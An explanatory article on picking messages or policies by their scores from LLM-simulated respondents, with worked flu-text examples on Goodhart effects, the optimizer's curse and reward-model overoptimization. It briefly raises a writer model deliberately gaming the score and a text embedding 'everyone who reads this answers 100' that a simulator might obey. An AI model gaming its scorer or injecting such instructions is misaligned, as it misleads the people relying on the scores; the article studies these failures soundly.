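# Choosing Messages and Policies with Simulated Audiences: Goodhart Effects and Human Tests

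## How simulated respondents are used to choose a message or policy

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. If the text describes a retired nurse of 60 and ends with a survey question, the model will usually continue with an answer, often one that such a nurse might give. Researchers have called these simulated respondents silicon samples, AI surrogates and synthetic participants. *Position: LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines the wider practice as using language models to generate data that researchers can treat as if it came from human subjects.

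People use simulated respondents to choose between versions of a message or policy. A health department with several drafts of a reminder, a shop with several page layouts or a ministry with several versions of a rule can test each version on a simulated audience and keep the one that does best. This method favours versions that work on people, but also versions that the simulation happens to overrate, and users cannot tell from the ranking which kind they have chosen. They need an experiment with real people to find out whether the chosen version still beats the alternatives.

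### One choice from start to finish

In an invented example, a city health department wants more residents to get a flu vaccine and can send each resident one text message. Staff write 25 texts. One gives the address of the nearest clinic, another tells of a grandmother in hospital, and a third mentions how many neighbours have already had the vaccine. These texts are the candidates, meaning the messages or policies from which an organisation chooses one.

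The staff then draw 400 demographic profiles to serve as the audience, matching the city's population on age, sex, education and income. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) uses the same method, matching these four attributes to the populations of earlier human studies and collecting one answer from each simulated person. Other studies use much more detailed profiles. A prompt printed in *LLM Personas as a Substitute for Field Experiments in Method Benchmarking* (2025) instructs the model to answer as a particular individual, consistently with that person's past survey responses. The prompt lists these responses at length, including the person's region, schooling and how they would split five dollars with a stranger. *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation* (2026) uses months of anonymised user activity to build profiles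 for testing web pages.

The model then receives one profile, one text and an outcome question: "How likely are you to get a flu vaccine this autumn, from 0 to 100?" The staff repeat this for every pairing of profile and text, and also put the question to every profile with no text as a control. That makes 26 × 400 = 10,400 short answers. Each answer is generated separately, so the simulated nurse's response to text 8 is not affected by text 7. A person who had just read 24 appeals about flu would be a poor judge of the 25th, which is one reason human experiments often give each text its own group of readers.

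The staff average the 400 answers for each text and subtract the control average to get the text's score. If the control average is 52 and text 14 averages 61, text 14 scores 9 points. Text 14 has the highest score, so it is the simulated winner, and the department sends it. *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* infers effects in the same way, by comparing simulated responses across conditions. The score depends on the whole simulator, which includes the model, its prompts and its profiles, and a change to any of them can change the ranking.

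A policy can go through the same steps. The text describes a rule, and the question is whether the person would support it or what they would do under it.

The human effect of text 14 is the average outcome among real people who received the text minus the average in a control group, the same subtraction used for the score. The two can be compared fairly only if they measure the same outcome. The department wants vaccinations, but an answer on a scale from 0 to 100 measures only intent, whether it comes from a real person or a simulated one.

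### Why researchers want to choose this way

Research with people is time-consuming, expensive and hard to replicate, Jacy Anthis says in Miller's *Social Science Moves In Silico* (2025), an article from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. In the flu example, suppose people's answers on the 0–100 scale have a standard deviation of 30 points. An experimenter would need about 14,000 readers per text to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference between two texts at the usual 5% significance level, or about 350,000 readers for all 25 texts. Simulated answers arrive almost at once and cost little.

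Most researchers who recommend the method recommend it for exploration. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) distinguish two approaches, using terms from the sociologists Kozlowski and Evans. Under "validate-then-simulate", a researcher shows that a model matches people on some studies, then relies on it for related ones without collecting new human data. Under "simulate-then-validate", the researcher simulates many designs, keeps the promising ones and tests those with people. A department using the first approach would send text 14 straight out, while one using the second would first test it and a few runners-up in a human experiment.

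Their example of the second way is a researcher who suspects that mindfulness exercises make students study more. There are many ways to design the exercise and measure studying, and only a small fraction of the combinations will show an effect. Small human pilots are a poor way to find these combinations, because when samples are small and only significant results go forward, many of those results are false positives. Simulation removes the shortage of responses but introduces the model's own bias. Adding ten thousand more profiles would steady the score of text 14 but would not correct any misjudgement of the text.

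Hullman and colleagues are wary even of this exploratory use. Where real effects are rare and small, a slight bias in screening can fill the shortlist with false leads. They cite a simulated rerun of 156 experiments in psychology and management in which models produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant with people. Simulated effects also tend to be too large, so some researchers propose using only their ranking. Hullman and colleagues answer that the ranking is also less precise than it looks, and that only comparison with human data in each domain can show how much less. They would like laboratories to report how they used simulation in the search, along with the final human results.

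Luke Hewitt, who has tested simulated experiments against real ones, told Miller that trust in the model matters less when it only helps to select experimental conditions or the wording of a question. That is reasonable if a human experiment follows, because a poor choice then does little more than make the research less efficient. It is much less reasonable for a department that sends the top text to the whole city without testing it. The same problem can arise in website testing. *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation* presents simulation as a way to pre-screen designs before a live A/B test, which shows visitors one of two versions at random. A team short of time could easily skip the live test and choose a design from the simulation alone.

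Predictions from simulated respondents have correlated strongly with the effects measured in people across a large archive of survey experiments, and statistical methods can correct simulated results using a smaller human sample. Neither fact establishes that choosing a message or policy by its simulated score leads to a better choice.

### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

Suppose the department later tests all 25 texts on real people. Text 14 raises the average answer by 3 points over the control group, while the average text raises it by 2 points and the best text by 5.

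People usually report the winner's advantage over the control, which is 3 points here. This shows that sending text 14 is better than sending nothing. But a text chosen at random, without any simulation, would also have been better than nothing, by 2 points on average.

The edge is how much better the simulated winner does with people than a candidate picked at random from the same set. Here it is 3 − 2 = 1 point. Of the three comparisons, only this one can show that selection helped. Perfect selection would have picked the 5-point text, for an edge of 3 points.

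The department can also compare the winner's effect on people, 3 points, with its simulated score of 9 points. The gap measures how much the simulation exaggerated the effect. It matters for forecasting how many doses to order, but the department can't use it to judge whether it chose well.

The three can come apart in almost any combination, as some invented cases show (all figures in points):

| Case | Winner's score | Winner's human effect | Average human effect of all 25 | Edge |
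|---|---|---|---|---|
| The department's result | 9 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| All texts work equally well, and the score is exact | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| The simulator triples every effect | 15 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| The simulator prefers a weak text | 9 | 1 | 2 | −1 |

In the second case, the forecast is perfect but the selection is worthless. In the third, the forecast is far off, but the department still gets the best text because the ranking is right. The last case is the worrying one because text 14 beats the control group, so readers of a report that gave only that comparison would count it as a success, even though a text drawn at random would have done better on average.

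An experiment that compares only the winner with a control therefore cannot measure the winner's edge over the other texts. People also have to see the rejected texts, or at least a random sample of them. Even then, a single choice is weak evidence, because a text picked at random will beat the average of its set about half the time, so a convincing test covers many choices.

### Role-played respondents and learned predictors

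Some scores involve no role-play. In its review of earlier work, *Ψ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for persuasive dialogue, describes both language models that play a conversation partner who then reports an opinion and reward models trained to grade arguments directly.

A learned predictor is trained on human results and estimates a message's effect directly, without using a profile or questioning an imaginary resident. If the health department had kept 300 old reminders and the vaccination rate that followed each, it could train a language model on those pairs and then use it to predict the effect of text 14. The department needs the archive to do this, whereas role-play requires only a model and some profiles.

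Trained predictors and role-played respondents are likely to go wrong in different places. A predictor trained on 300 serious reminders has no data on how people react to a joke about flu. Role-played residents will respond to the joke, but their response depends on how the model imitates people, which may differ from how people behave. Adding real data to the profiles does not turn role-play into a trained predictor. In *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation*, the agents still answer in character, and the user records only shape the character.

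### How hard the search pushes

Optimisation pressure is how hard a search pushes up the score. With a fixed set, the department scores its 25 texts without changing them or adding more. The pressure is mild, and at worst the department chooses the least effective of 25 texts that its own staff were willing to send.

It could instead ask a language model to write n new texts, where n might be 25 or 25,000, and keep the one with the highest score. Adding texts to the batch can never lower the top score, even if the new top-scoring text has less effect on people. A random text from the same batch is still a fair comparison for the winner.

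Training the writing model itself is the strongest way to optimize for the simulator's score. The model writes a text, the simulator scores it, and a training step makes texts like the high-scoring ones more probable. Repeating this cycle many times is reinforcement learning, which *Ψ-Bench* says earlier work used to make models more persuasive. After enough rounds, the model may produce texts that were so improbable before training that no batch of practical size would have contained them. There is no longer a set from which to draw a random text for comparison, so the nearest equivalent is a text from the same model before training.

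### Goodhart's law

The worry about optimizing for a score is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. In a 1975 paper on monetary management in the United Kingdom, he observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) opens with the shorter, better-known version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

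That sentence covers several different failures, which *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts into four types. In each, optimising a proxy destroys its statistical link with the goal. In the flu example, the proxy is the score and the goal is the effect on people.

- In regressional Goodhart, the proxy is the goal plus some error, so whoever selects for a high proxy also selects for a high error.
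- In extremal Goodhart, selection leads to unusual cases, where the relationship seen among ordinary ones no longer holds.
- In causal Goodhart, the person in charge intervenes in a way that changes how the proxy and the goal are connected.
- In adversarial Goodhart, someone else with different goals acts on the knowledge that the proxy will decide.

The regressional and extremal Goodhart effects matter most for choosing messages, because selection alone can produce them. Manheim and Garrabrant derive both from a rule that keeps whatever scores above a threshold, and ranking 25 texts is a rule of that kind. They regard the regressional effect as unavoidable with any inexact measure.

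Causal Goodhart can arise when a writer adds a feature that is correlated with good texts but doesn't make them better. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of what happens when a search optimizes too hard for a learned quality rating, gives the example of length. If informative answers tend to be longer, the rating may favor length, and the search then returns longer answers that are no better. According to the study, the result would probably look much like regressional Goodhart in the data, so discussing it separately would add little here.

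Adversarial Goodhart requires a person or model to game the score deliberately. According to the same 2022 study, its own models were too weak to do this, but later ones might not be. It can't happen with a list of texts written before anyone had picked a simulator. An advertising agency whose fee depends on the score would have an opportunity to game it, and a capable writer model in training might too.

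*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of rational agents, likens the difference between the regressional and extremal variants to that between interpolation and extrapolation. If the department's problem is regressional, and the errors are about the same size for every text, it can discount the predicted 9 points and still send text 14, which remains the best bet. If the problem is extremal, text 14 may be the wrong text to send, even if the simulated respondents have a good record with ordinary texts.

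## Why the top-scoring message usually does worse than its score

*Embedded Agency* says that regressional Goodhart, in which the top score is partly due to a lucky error, is more commonly known as the optimizer's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that anyone who picks the option with the highest imperfect estimate and takes that estimate at face value should expect to be disappointed, even if the estimates are unbiased.

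When three options have the same true value and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is 0.85 too high on average. This overestimate shrinks when the options' true values differ, because the winner then depends more on true value and less on luck. It shrinks more slowly than Smith and Winkler's 2006 paper reported. Their 2007 correction puts the average overestimate at 0.54, rather than 0.22, when neighbouring options are one standard deviation apart, and at 0.21 when they are two apart. At two apart, the best option has the highest estimate 92% of the time.

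So the loss depends on how large the errors are compared with the real differences between the texts.

### How much of a high score survives

It is easiest to measure everything from the average text. Let V be how far a text's human effect lies above that average, and let E be the simulator's error. The score, also measured from the average, is

S = V + E.

Assume that V and E are independent and that both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Manheim and Garrabrant use the same model for regressional Goodhart. The within-set correlation, r, is the correlation between scores and human effects among texts competing for the same choice. Its square is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between texts:

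r² = Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(E)).

Suppose a text scores S points above average. For normal variables, the expected value of V is S × Cov(V, S) / Var(S). Because the error is independent of V, Cov(V, S) equals Var(V), and the ratio equals r². The text should therefore be r² × S points above average with people. If r is 0.5, its expected advantage with people is a quarter of its advantage in score.

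The next step is to choose the best of n texts. Write σ for the standard deviation of V, so that the scores have a standard deviation of σ / r. The largest of n random draws from a standard normal distribution has an average value that depends only on n. Call it m. It is 0.56 for two draws and 1.97 for 25. The top score is then m × σ / r above average, and multiplying by r² gives the winner's expected human effect:

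expected edge = r × σ × m.

A perfect scorer has r = 1, so r is also the fraction of the best possible gain that the department gets by choosing with the simulator. The formula depends on the simulator only through the correlation, so tripling every effect the simulator predicts, as in the earlier table, doesn't reduce the department's gain.

Suppose the human effects of the health department's texts have a standard deviation of 2 points. Comparisons of simulated and human results in archives of real experiments have found correlations of 0.47 and 0.27. The top-scoring text out of 25 scores about 8.4 points above average, but its expected effect on people is only 1.8 points above average if the correlation is 0.47, and 1.1 points if it is 0.27. If the scores predicted human effects perfectly, the expected effect would be 3.9 points above average.

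In the second case, the winner scores 14.6 points above average. The less accurate simulator produces the higher top score because its larger errors spread the scores further apart. A department comparing two simulators would therefore be wrong to prefer the one whose best message scored higher.

### What more searching buys

The same formula shows what happens when the department scores more texts of the same kind. All figures are expected points above the average text.

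| Texts scored | Top score (r = 0.47) | Human effect (r = 0.47) | Human effect (r = 0.27) | Human effect (perfect scorer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 2.3 |
| 25 | 8.4 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 3.9 |
| 100 | 10.7 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 13.8 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 6.5 |
| 25,000 | 17.3 | 3.8 | 2.2 | 8.1 |

Scoring more texts keeps raising the human effect, but each further gain takes far more texts. Going from 25 texts to 25,000 only about doubles the effect. A department with lower accuracy (r = 0.27) would have to score about 1,900 texts to do as well as one with higher accuracy (r = 0.47) that scores 25.

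If this were the only kind of error, the message with the highest simulated score would still be the best bet, and searching harder would still help. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* derives the same shrinkage formula for learned quality ratings and also concludes that, under this condition, true quality must keep rising with the rating. *Goodhart Taxonomy*, the essay in which Garrabrant first set out the four variants, calls the regressional one "by far the most benign". But the conclusion depends on the assumptions about E. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* proves that when large errors are common enough, pushing the score higher can become useless or even harmful.

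The top-scoring text is also the best bet only on average. If the department takes two texts at random, the chance that the simulator ranks them correctly is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, with the arcsine in radians. This is 66% for r = 0.47 and 59% for r = 0.27, compared with 50% for guessing. Choosing the top text of 25 is more reliable than ordering a random pair, because the top score is usually well above average. Still, about one in six top-scoring texts would have a below-average effect on people at r = 0.47, and nearly three in ten at r = 0.27.

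Smith and Winkler propose adjusting the estimates with Bayesian methods, which here means multiplying each text's distance from the average by r². This reduces 8.4 points to 1.8 and gives the department a sensible forecast. If the errors are equally large for every text, the adjustment doesn't change the ranking, so the department still chooses the same text.

The order of the messages can change when the simulator is much less reliable for some texts than for others. Suppose a joke scores 8 points above average and a plain reminder 6, but the simulator's error has a variance of 14 for jokes and 4 for reminders. Since V has a variance of 4, the joke keeps 4/18 of its advantage and the reminder keeps 4/8. The expected human effect is 1.8 points for the joke and 3 for the reminder, so the department should send the reminder. To make this correction, it needs results from people that show how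 large the simulator's errors are for each kind of text.

### Errors that a larger simulated audience cannot remove

The error E has two parts. One is sampling noise. The department scored its texts with these 400 simulated answers, and another 400 would have given slightly different averages. The other is persistent simulator error, which would remain even with an unlimited number of answers. If the model overrates stories about grandmothers in hospital, it will overrate them with every new batch of profiles.

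Suppose the simulated answers have a standard deviation of 30 points, as people's answers did in the earlier calculation. The average of 400 answers then has sampling noise of 30/√400 = 1.5 points. With r = 0.47, the total error has a standard deviation of about 3.8 points, which leaves about 3.4 for the persistent part. (Variances add up here, standard deviations do not.) The department could then expect the following from different audience sizes:

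| Simulated answers per text | r | Expected edge, best of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.32 | 1.3 |
| 400 | 0.47 | 1.8 |
| 40,000 | 0.50 | 2.0 |

The first tenfold increase is well worth making, but the next hundredfold increase adds little more than a tenth of a point because nearly all the remaining error is persistent. Noise in the control average doesn't affect the choice, because the department subtracts the same control average from every text's result, so any error in it shifts all 25 scores by the same amount.

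Persistent error is also hard to detect without testing messages on people. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) shows that it is not enough to check whether simulated residents answer ordinary survey questions as real residents do. Its language models predicted individual answers about as well as two conventional models trained on survey data, with an average error only 1.07 times as large, but the two kinds of model still differed in how accurately they estimated treatment effects. Before running an experiment, a team can select prompts only by how well they reproduce the answers of people who received no treatment. When the researchers selected prompts this way, the estimates of treatment effects got worse.

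Another check is to score the winning message again with new simulated respondents. *Goodhart Taxonomy* recommends a similar way to get an unbiased estimate, choosing with one proxy and then evaluating the choice with a second whose errors are independent of the first's. With 400 new profiles, the sampling noise is independent, but the persistent error is not, because the new profiles use the same model and prompt as the first 400. A different language model would help only to the extent that it made different mistakes.

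*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives a mathematical example in which such checks fail completely. The predictive model is accurate, stable and well calibrated on past data. The data come from random assignment, and the analyst chooses a treatment using one part of the sample and evaluates it on another. But the model has the wrong form, and its largest errors occur where there are few observations. The treatment it ranks first is among those poorly observed cases, and its actual benefit is zero. The example is deliberately stylised, but the paper argues that ordinary linear regression with many variables can go wrong in the same way.

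### Rewriting the winner and choosing again

A department may also go through several rounds. In each round, a language model rewrites the current message in a few ways, the same simulated audience scores the rewrites, and a rewrite that scores higher replaces the current message. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) studies similar loops, in which models rewrote task instructions instead of public messages and the score was accuracy on a small set of test questions. Hu and Tang measured how good each instruction really was on 600 further questions that the loop never saw.

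The first rewrite of a crude one-sentence instruction was often an improvement. After that, only 4 to 39% of rewrites were better than the instruction they would replace, depending on the model and task. So the best-scoring of four rewrites may well be worse than the text already in use, even though it will still beat a random one of the four on average.

A loop can accept such a text and report progress. Suppose a rewrite is truly 2 points worse than the current text, and the noise in comparing the two has a standard deviation of 2 points. The rewrite will look better about one time in six. When it does, the noise favours it by about 3 points on average, so the department sees a gain of about 1 point and adopts a text that is 2 points worse. This becomes more likely to happen as the loop tests more rewrites.

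In Hu and Tang's preregistered experiments, the loops reused the same test questions in every round. With 16 questions, the final instruction's score was 13 to 20 points above its accuracy on unseen questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. The problem was clearer in a smaller experiment that used a newer model and started from an instruction that already worked well. With 16 questions, scores rose by 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, but accuracy on unseen questions fell by 2.2 points on one task and did not change on the other.

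The exaggeration did not grow without limit. Once an instruction with a lucky score is in place, a rewrite has to beat that inflated score, so later changes become harder to accept. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. Their data fit the explanation, although they did not isolate lock-in as the cause. Lock-in may keep some good changes out of a loop as well as some bad ones.

Stricter rules for accepting a rewrite did not help over whole runs. More test questions led to better instructions for sorting questions into categories, but not for school mathematics. Measuring the final gain on 64 unseen questions removed the average bias from the reported figure. This corrects the report more than it improves the search, and a single estimate was still wrong by about 6 points.

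Hu and Tang's test questions have correct answers, so new questions expose an instruction that scored well by luck. A department rewriting its flu text has a harder problem, because drawing new profiles in every round keeps it from tuning the text to 400 particular ones but doesn't remove the simulator's persistent error. If the simulator overrates the effect of guilt, each round may favour a text that uses a little more of it, and the scores will look like steady improvement.

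### A high correlation can hide poor choices

The calculations so far use the within-set correlation. Studies often report a correlation across all their messages and topics together, which can be much higher. For example, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues) reports r = 0.85 over 476 effects pooled from 70 experiments. This figure does not imply that the simulator captures 85% of the possible gain whenever someone uses it to choose a message.

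Suppose the health department runs many campaigns, on subjects such as flu, blood donation and smoking. People are easier to influence on some subjects than on others, and the campaigns' average effects have a standard deviation of 6 points. The simulator predicts these averages perfectly. Within each campaign, the texts' effects have the usual standard deviation of 2 points, and their correlation with the simulator's scores, r, is 0.47. If an analyst pools the texts from all the campaigns, the correlation rises to 0.86. Most of that correlation comes from predicting differences between subjects, which doesn't help someone choose among flu texts.

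In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) found this pattern in a related task. He had a language model grade four chatbot answers to each of 5,000 prompts, then compared its grades with reference scores. The correlation was 0.47 over all the answers but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. (These values match those in the flu example by coincidence.) Picking the top-graded answer captured only 21% of the gain that perfect selection would have achieved over a random pick. It found the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random pick.

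This happened because differences between prompts accounted for 81% of the variation in the reference scores and 74% of the variation in the grades, and those differences don't help anyone choose between answers to the same prompt. Coarse grading made the problem worse, because the model used only about 20 different grades and gave two answers to the same prompt the same grade in about two thirds of comparisons. Averages over 400 simulated residents will seldom tie, so this part of the loss may be smaller for them.

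Landesberg also tested five language models as graders on a shared sample of about 500 prompts. If the normal model is roughly right, each one should capture a fraction of the possible gain close to its within-set correlation, and this is nearly what happened:

| Correlation over all answers | Correlation within a prompt | Share of possible gain captured |
|---|---|---|
| 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
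| 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

Five graders is a small sample, and Landesberg notes that the reference scores are themselves only a proxy for quality. Still, the middle column predicts the last column much better than the first column does.

The choice of test material can also raise the overall correlation. When Landesberg added deliberately unhelpful answers to the comparison, it rose from 0.47 to 0.82, but the grader was no better at telling the good answers apart. A department that tests its simulator on a mix of careful drafts and very poor ones would get a similarly inflated correlation.

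### What it costs to check the winner

The most direct test of the winner's edge compares two groups of residents. Everyone in the first group receives the simulated winner, and each person in the second receives one of the 25 texts, drawn at random. The difference between the groups' results is the edge, so the department doesn't need a separate group for every text.

The difficulty is the size of the groups. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, a common rule gives the number of people per group as

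n = 16 × variance / difference².

A yes/no outcome such as getting vaccinated has a variance of 0.25 when about half of people do it. With r = 0.47, the expected edge before rounding is 1.85 percentage points, or 0.0185. The rule gives 16 × 0.25 / 0.0185², or about 11,700 people in each group. With r = 0.27, the edge is smaller and each group needs about 35,500 people. Asking residents how likely they are to get vaccinated, on a scale from 0 to 100 with a standard deviation of 30, would cut the 11,700 to about 4,200, but the department would be measuring intentions instead of vaccinations.

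Comparing the winner with no message takes far fewer people. If the average text raises vaccination by 2 points, the winner should raise it by 3.85, and a test against an untreated control group needs only about 2,700 people per group. This may be one reason people so often report that comparison instead of the winner's advantage over the average text.

Small tests are nearly useless for measuring the edge. With 1,000 people per group, the difference between the groups has a standard error of 2.2 points, which is larger than the expected edge. A test of that size would often show no benefit from using a skilled simulator, and would sometimes make a text chosen by a useless one look excellent.

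The department might instead test several high-scoring texts on people and send the one that does best. That is a reasonable way to choose, but the winner's curse applies to human tests too. According to *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on selection in randomised experiments, uncorrected results are usually good enough for picking the best treatment, but the winner's measured effect is too high on average. To forecast how many doses to order, the department would have to correct that figure or test the chosen text again on a new group of people.

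## When searching further lowers the real effect

In the calculations so far, every text had the same kind of error, so one correlation, r, applied to both weak and strong drafts. But the department can measure r only on texts it already has, and most of those are ordinary. Extremal Goodhart occurs when that correlation fails among the unusual texts that a strong search finds.

Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways that searching further can lower the real effect. The first is model insufficiency, where the proxy is a simplification that works well enough in the range where someone checked it. Suppose a little guilt in a reminder makes people more willing to get vaccinated, but a lot of guilt makes them stop reading. A simulator that treats the effect as a straight line will be accurate for mild texts but rate the most reproachful text highest. The second is a change in regime, where a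 different rule applies in the extreme region. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design tolerance. Something similar might happen with a text message that included the words "everyone who reads this answers 100". A language model could follow that as an instruction, while a resident would just find it odd.

### How a search reaches unusual texts

A search can find such texts simply by sampling many. If a small share q of a writer's texts trigger a large error, a batch of n texts contains at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. Because the writer has not changed, a large enough random sample of its texts tested on people would also include some such texts.

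A search can also change the writing model, as when the department trains it on the score. No sample of the earlier texts, however large, would then show how the simulator misjudges the new ones. *Embedded Agency* says extremal failures are harder to anticipate than regressional ones, because the system's behaviour changes sharply as it is scaled up.

The department can reduce the first risk by scoring fewer texts. It has to stop training earlier or keep testing new texts on people during training to reduce the second.

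### An example with one bad text in 200

Suppose ordinary texts behave as before, with r = 0.47 and effects on people that have a standard deviation of 2 points. But one text in 200 triggers an error so large that the text outscores every ordinary one, and its effect on people is 1 point below average. These numbers are invented.

A batch of n texts contains no bad text with probability 0.995ⁿ. The winner is then the best-scoring ordinary text, and its expected effect is r × σ × m = 0.94 × m, where m is again the average maximum of n standard normal draws. If the batch does contain a bad text, that text wins and the effect is −1. Together,

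expected human effect = 0.995ⁿ × 0.94 × m − (1 − 0.995ⁿ).

For 100 texts, m is 2.51 and 0.995ⁿ is 0.606. The expected effect is 0.606 × 2.36 − 0.394, or about 1.0 point.

| Texts scored | Chance of at least one bad text | Expected effect without bad texts | Expected effect with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 30 | 14% | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 39% | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| 300 | 78% | 2.7 | −0.2 |
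| 1,000 | 99% | 3.0 | −1.0 |

The expected effect peaks at about 28 texts and hardly changes between 20 and 40. Beyond about 260 texts, the department would do better to pick one at random. The top score keeps rising, so the department can't detect the decline from the simulator's scores.

An ordinary check of the simulator probably wouldn't reveal the problem either. If the bad texts score 20 points above average, they lower the correlation across all texts only from 0.47 to 0.43. A validation study of 50 randomly chosen texts would contain no bad text 78% of the time, and the department would need about 600 texts for a 95% chance of including one. Testing the winner of a large search is far cheaper. With 1,000 texts, the winner should be 3 points better than a random text if there are no bad texts, and 1 point worse if there are. By the rule used earlier, about 2,500 people per group are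 enough to detect a 4-point difference in vaccination rates.

Where the expected effect peaks depends heavily on how rare the bad texts are. If one text in 20,000 were bad, the department could score about 1,300 texts before the expected effect began to fall. No one can determine that rate from the simulator's scores.

### Light and heavy tails

A search can also become useless when all errors come from one smooth distribution, without the separate kind of bad text in the example. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows when this happens if we keep every option that scores above a threshold. As before, the score is S = V + E, where V is the true value and E is the error.

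Their result concerns heavy-tailed errors, for which the chance of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. They assume that the true value V and the error E are independent, that V has a finite mean, and that E is subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. The tail of V must also be sufficiently lighter than that of E. Under these conditions, as the threshold rises without limit, the average true value of the options that pass it returns to the average of all options, so selection gains nothing.

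When errors have light tails, by contrast, the average true value of the selected options can grow without limit as selection becomes stricter. This happens if V and E are independent, V has a finite mean and no upper limit, and the chance of a large error shrinks faster than any exponential. Normal errors meet this last condition.

The difference comes from how texts get extreme scores. A text can score 40 points above average with an average real effect and an error of 40, or with a real effect 8 points above average and an error of 32. A real effect that large is four standard deviations above average, which only about one text in 30,000 achieves. If the chance of a large error falls with the square of its size, errors above 32 are only about 1.6 times as common as errors above 40, so nearly every text with that score has an ordinary effect. With the normal errors of the flu example, errors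 above 32 are hundreds of millions of times as common as errors above 40. This more than offsets the rarity of large real effects, so most of the top-scoring texts have one.

These results concern mathematical limits, but a flu text's effect and its score on a scale from 0 to 100 are both bounded. Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded quantity cannot be strictly heavy-tailed, but can behave as if it were over the range that matters.

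Independence is the more serious assumption. They give an example in which the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every true value, but selection still achieves nothing in the limit. The scorer scores very good and very bad options exactly and makes errors only on middling ones, so the highest scores all go to middling options with errors in their favor. In the flu case, a simulator might score strong and weak reminders accurately but make large errors on a few middling ones.

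Heavy tails alone also don't explain why a winner would do worse than a random text. If the errors are independent of the texts' real effects, the winner's expected effect falls towards the average but not below it. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* finds a negative correlation between score and true value among the top scores when the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, which is consistent with a fall from a peak back to the average. For the winner to do worse than average, as in the example with one bad text in 200, the largest errors must tend to occur on texts that work badly. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) sets out to classify how severe the Goodhart effect is without assuming independence.

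### Measurements on reward models

The best-known measurements of a rise and fall come from the training of chatbots. The scorer there is a reward model, a language model trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. It is closer to a learned predictor than to a simulated resident. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* used a large reward model in place of people because human judgments would have cost too much. The researchers trained smaller reward models on the large model's labels for pairs of answers, then selected answers with a small model and checked them with the large one.

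They measured optimisation pressure by the KL divergence, which expresses how far the selected answers have moved from what the original writer tends to produce. For the best of n answers it is log n − (n − 1)/n, or 2.3 for 25 answers and 5.9 for 1,000. Writing d for its square root, they found that the gain in true quality followed

gain = d(α − βd) for the best of n, and

gain = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

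The constants α and β depend on the scorer. The researchers fitted the best-of-n curve on searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results of searches of up to 60,000.

According to the best-of-n formula, the gain peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. If it peaked at 25 answers, it would fall to zero at about 23,000. That decline is much slower than in the flu example, where the expected effect peaked at 28 texts and was gone by 260.

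The constants α and β roughly correspond to the regressional and extremal accounts. Under the regressional account, the gain is proportional to m. In a large search, m grows roughly in line with d, so a plot of the gain against d would be nearly straight. The study attributes the gap between α and the higher slope of the predicted score to the regressional effect, and the downward bend, β, mostly to the extremal effect. Larger reward models had a smaller β. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Above that, more data brought better results and less decline.

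These experiments are old, and their greatest weakness is that they used another model in place of people. The researchers acknowledge that reward models' errors may be substantially correlated, so the results may not carry over to human judgments. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar curve for methods that train a chatbot on preferences without a separate reward model, again using a model, GPT-4, in place of human judges. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted those results well, although a quadratic curve in d fitted about as well.

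Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, using tens of thousands of random and model-written texts. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, and a targeted search for high-scoring strings found nothing extreme. If error and quality were independent, light-tailed errors should not make quality fall as the search continues. They therefore suspect that the two are related, because answers chosen for a large error may have features that people dislike. They could not rule out that a better search would find heavy tails, or that the 2022 reward models had them.

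The useful amount of search depends on how much human data the scorer has learned from. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, again labelled by a larger model, and searched up to 8,192 answers per prompt. The peak gain grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by only 40%. For the smallest reward model, log M without the square root fitted almost equally well (R² of 0.990 against 0.992), so the exact form remains uncertain.

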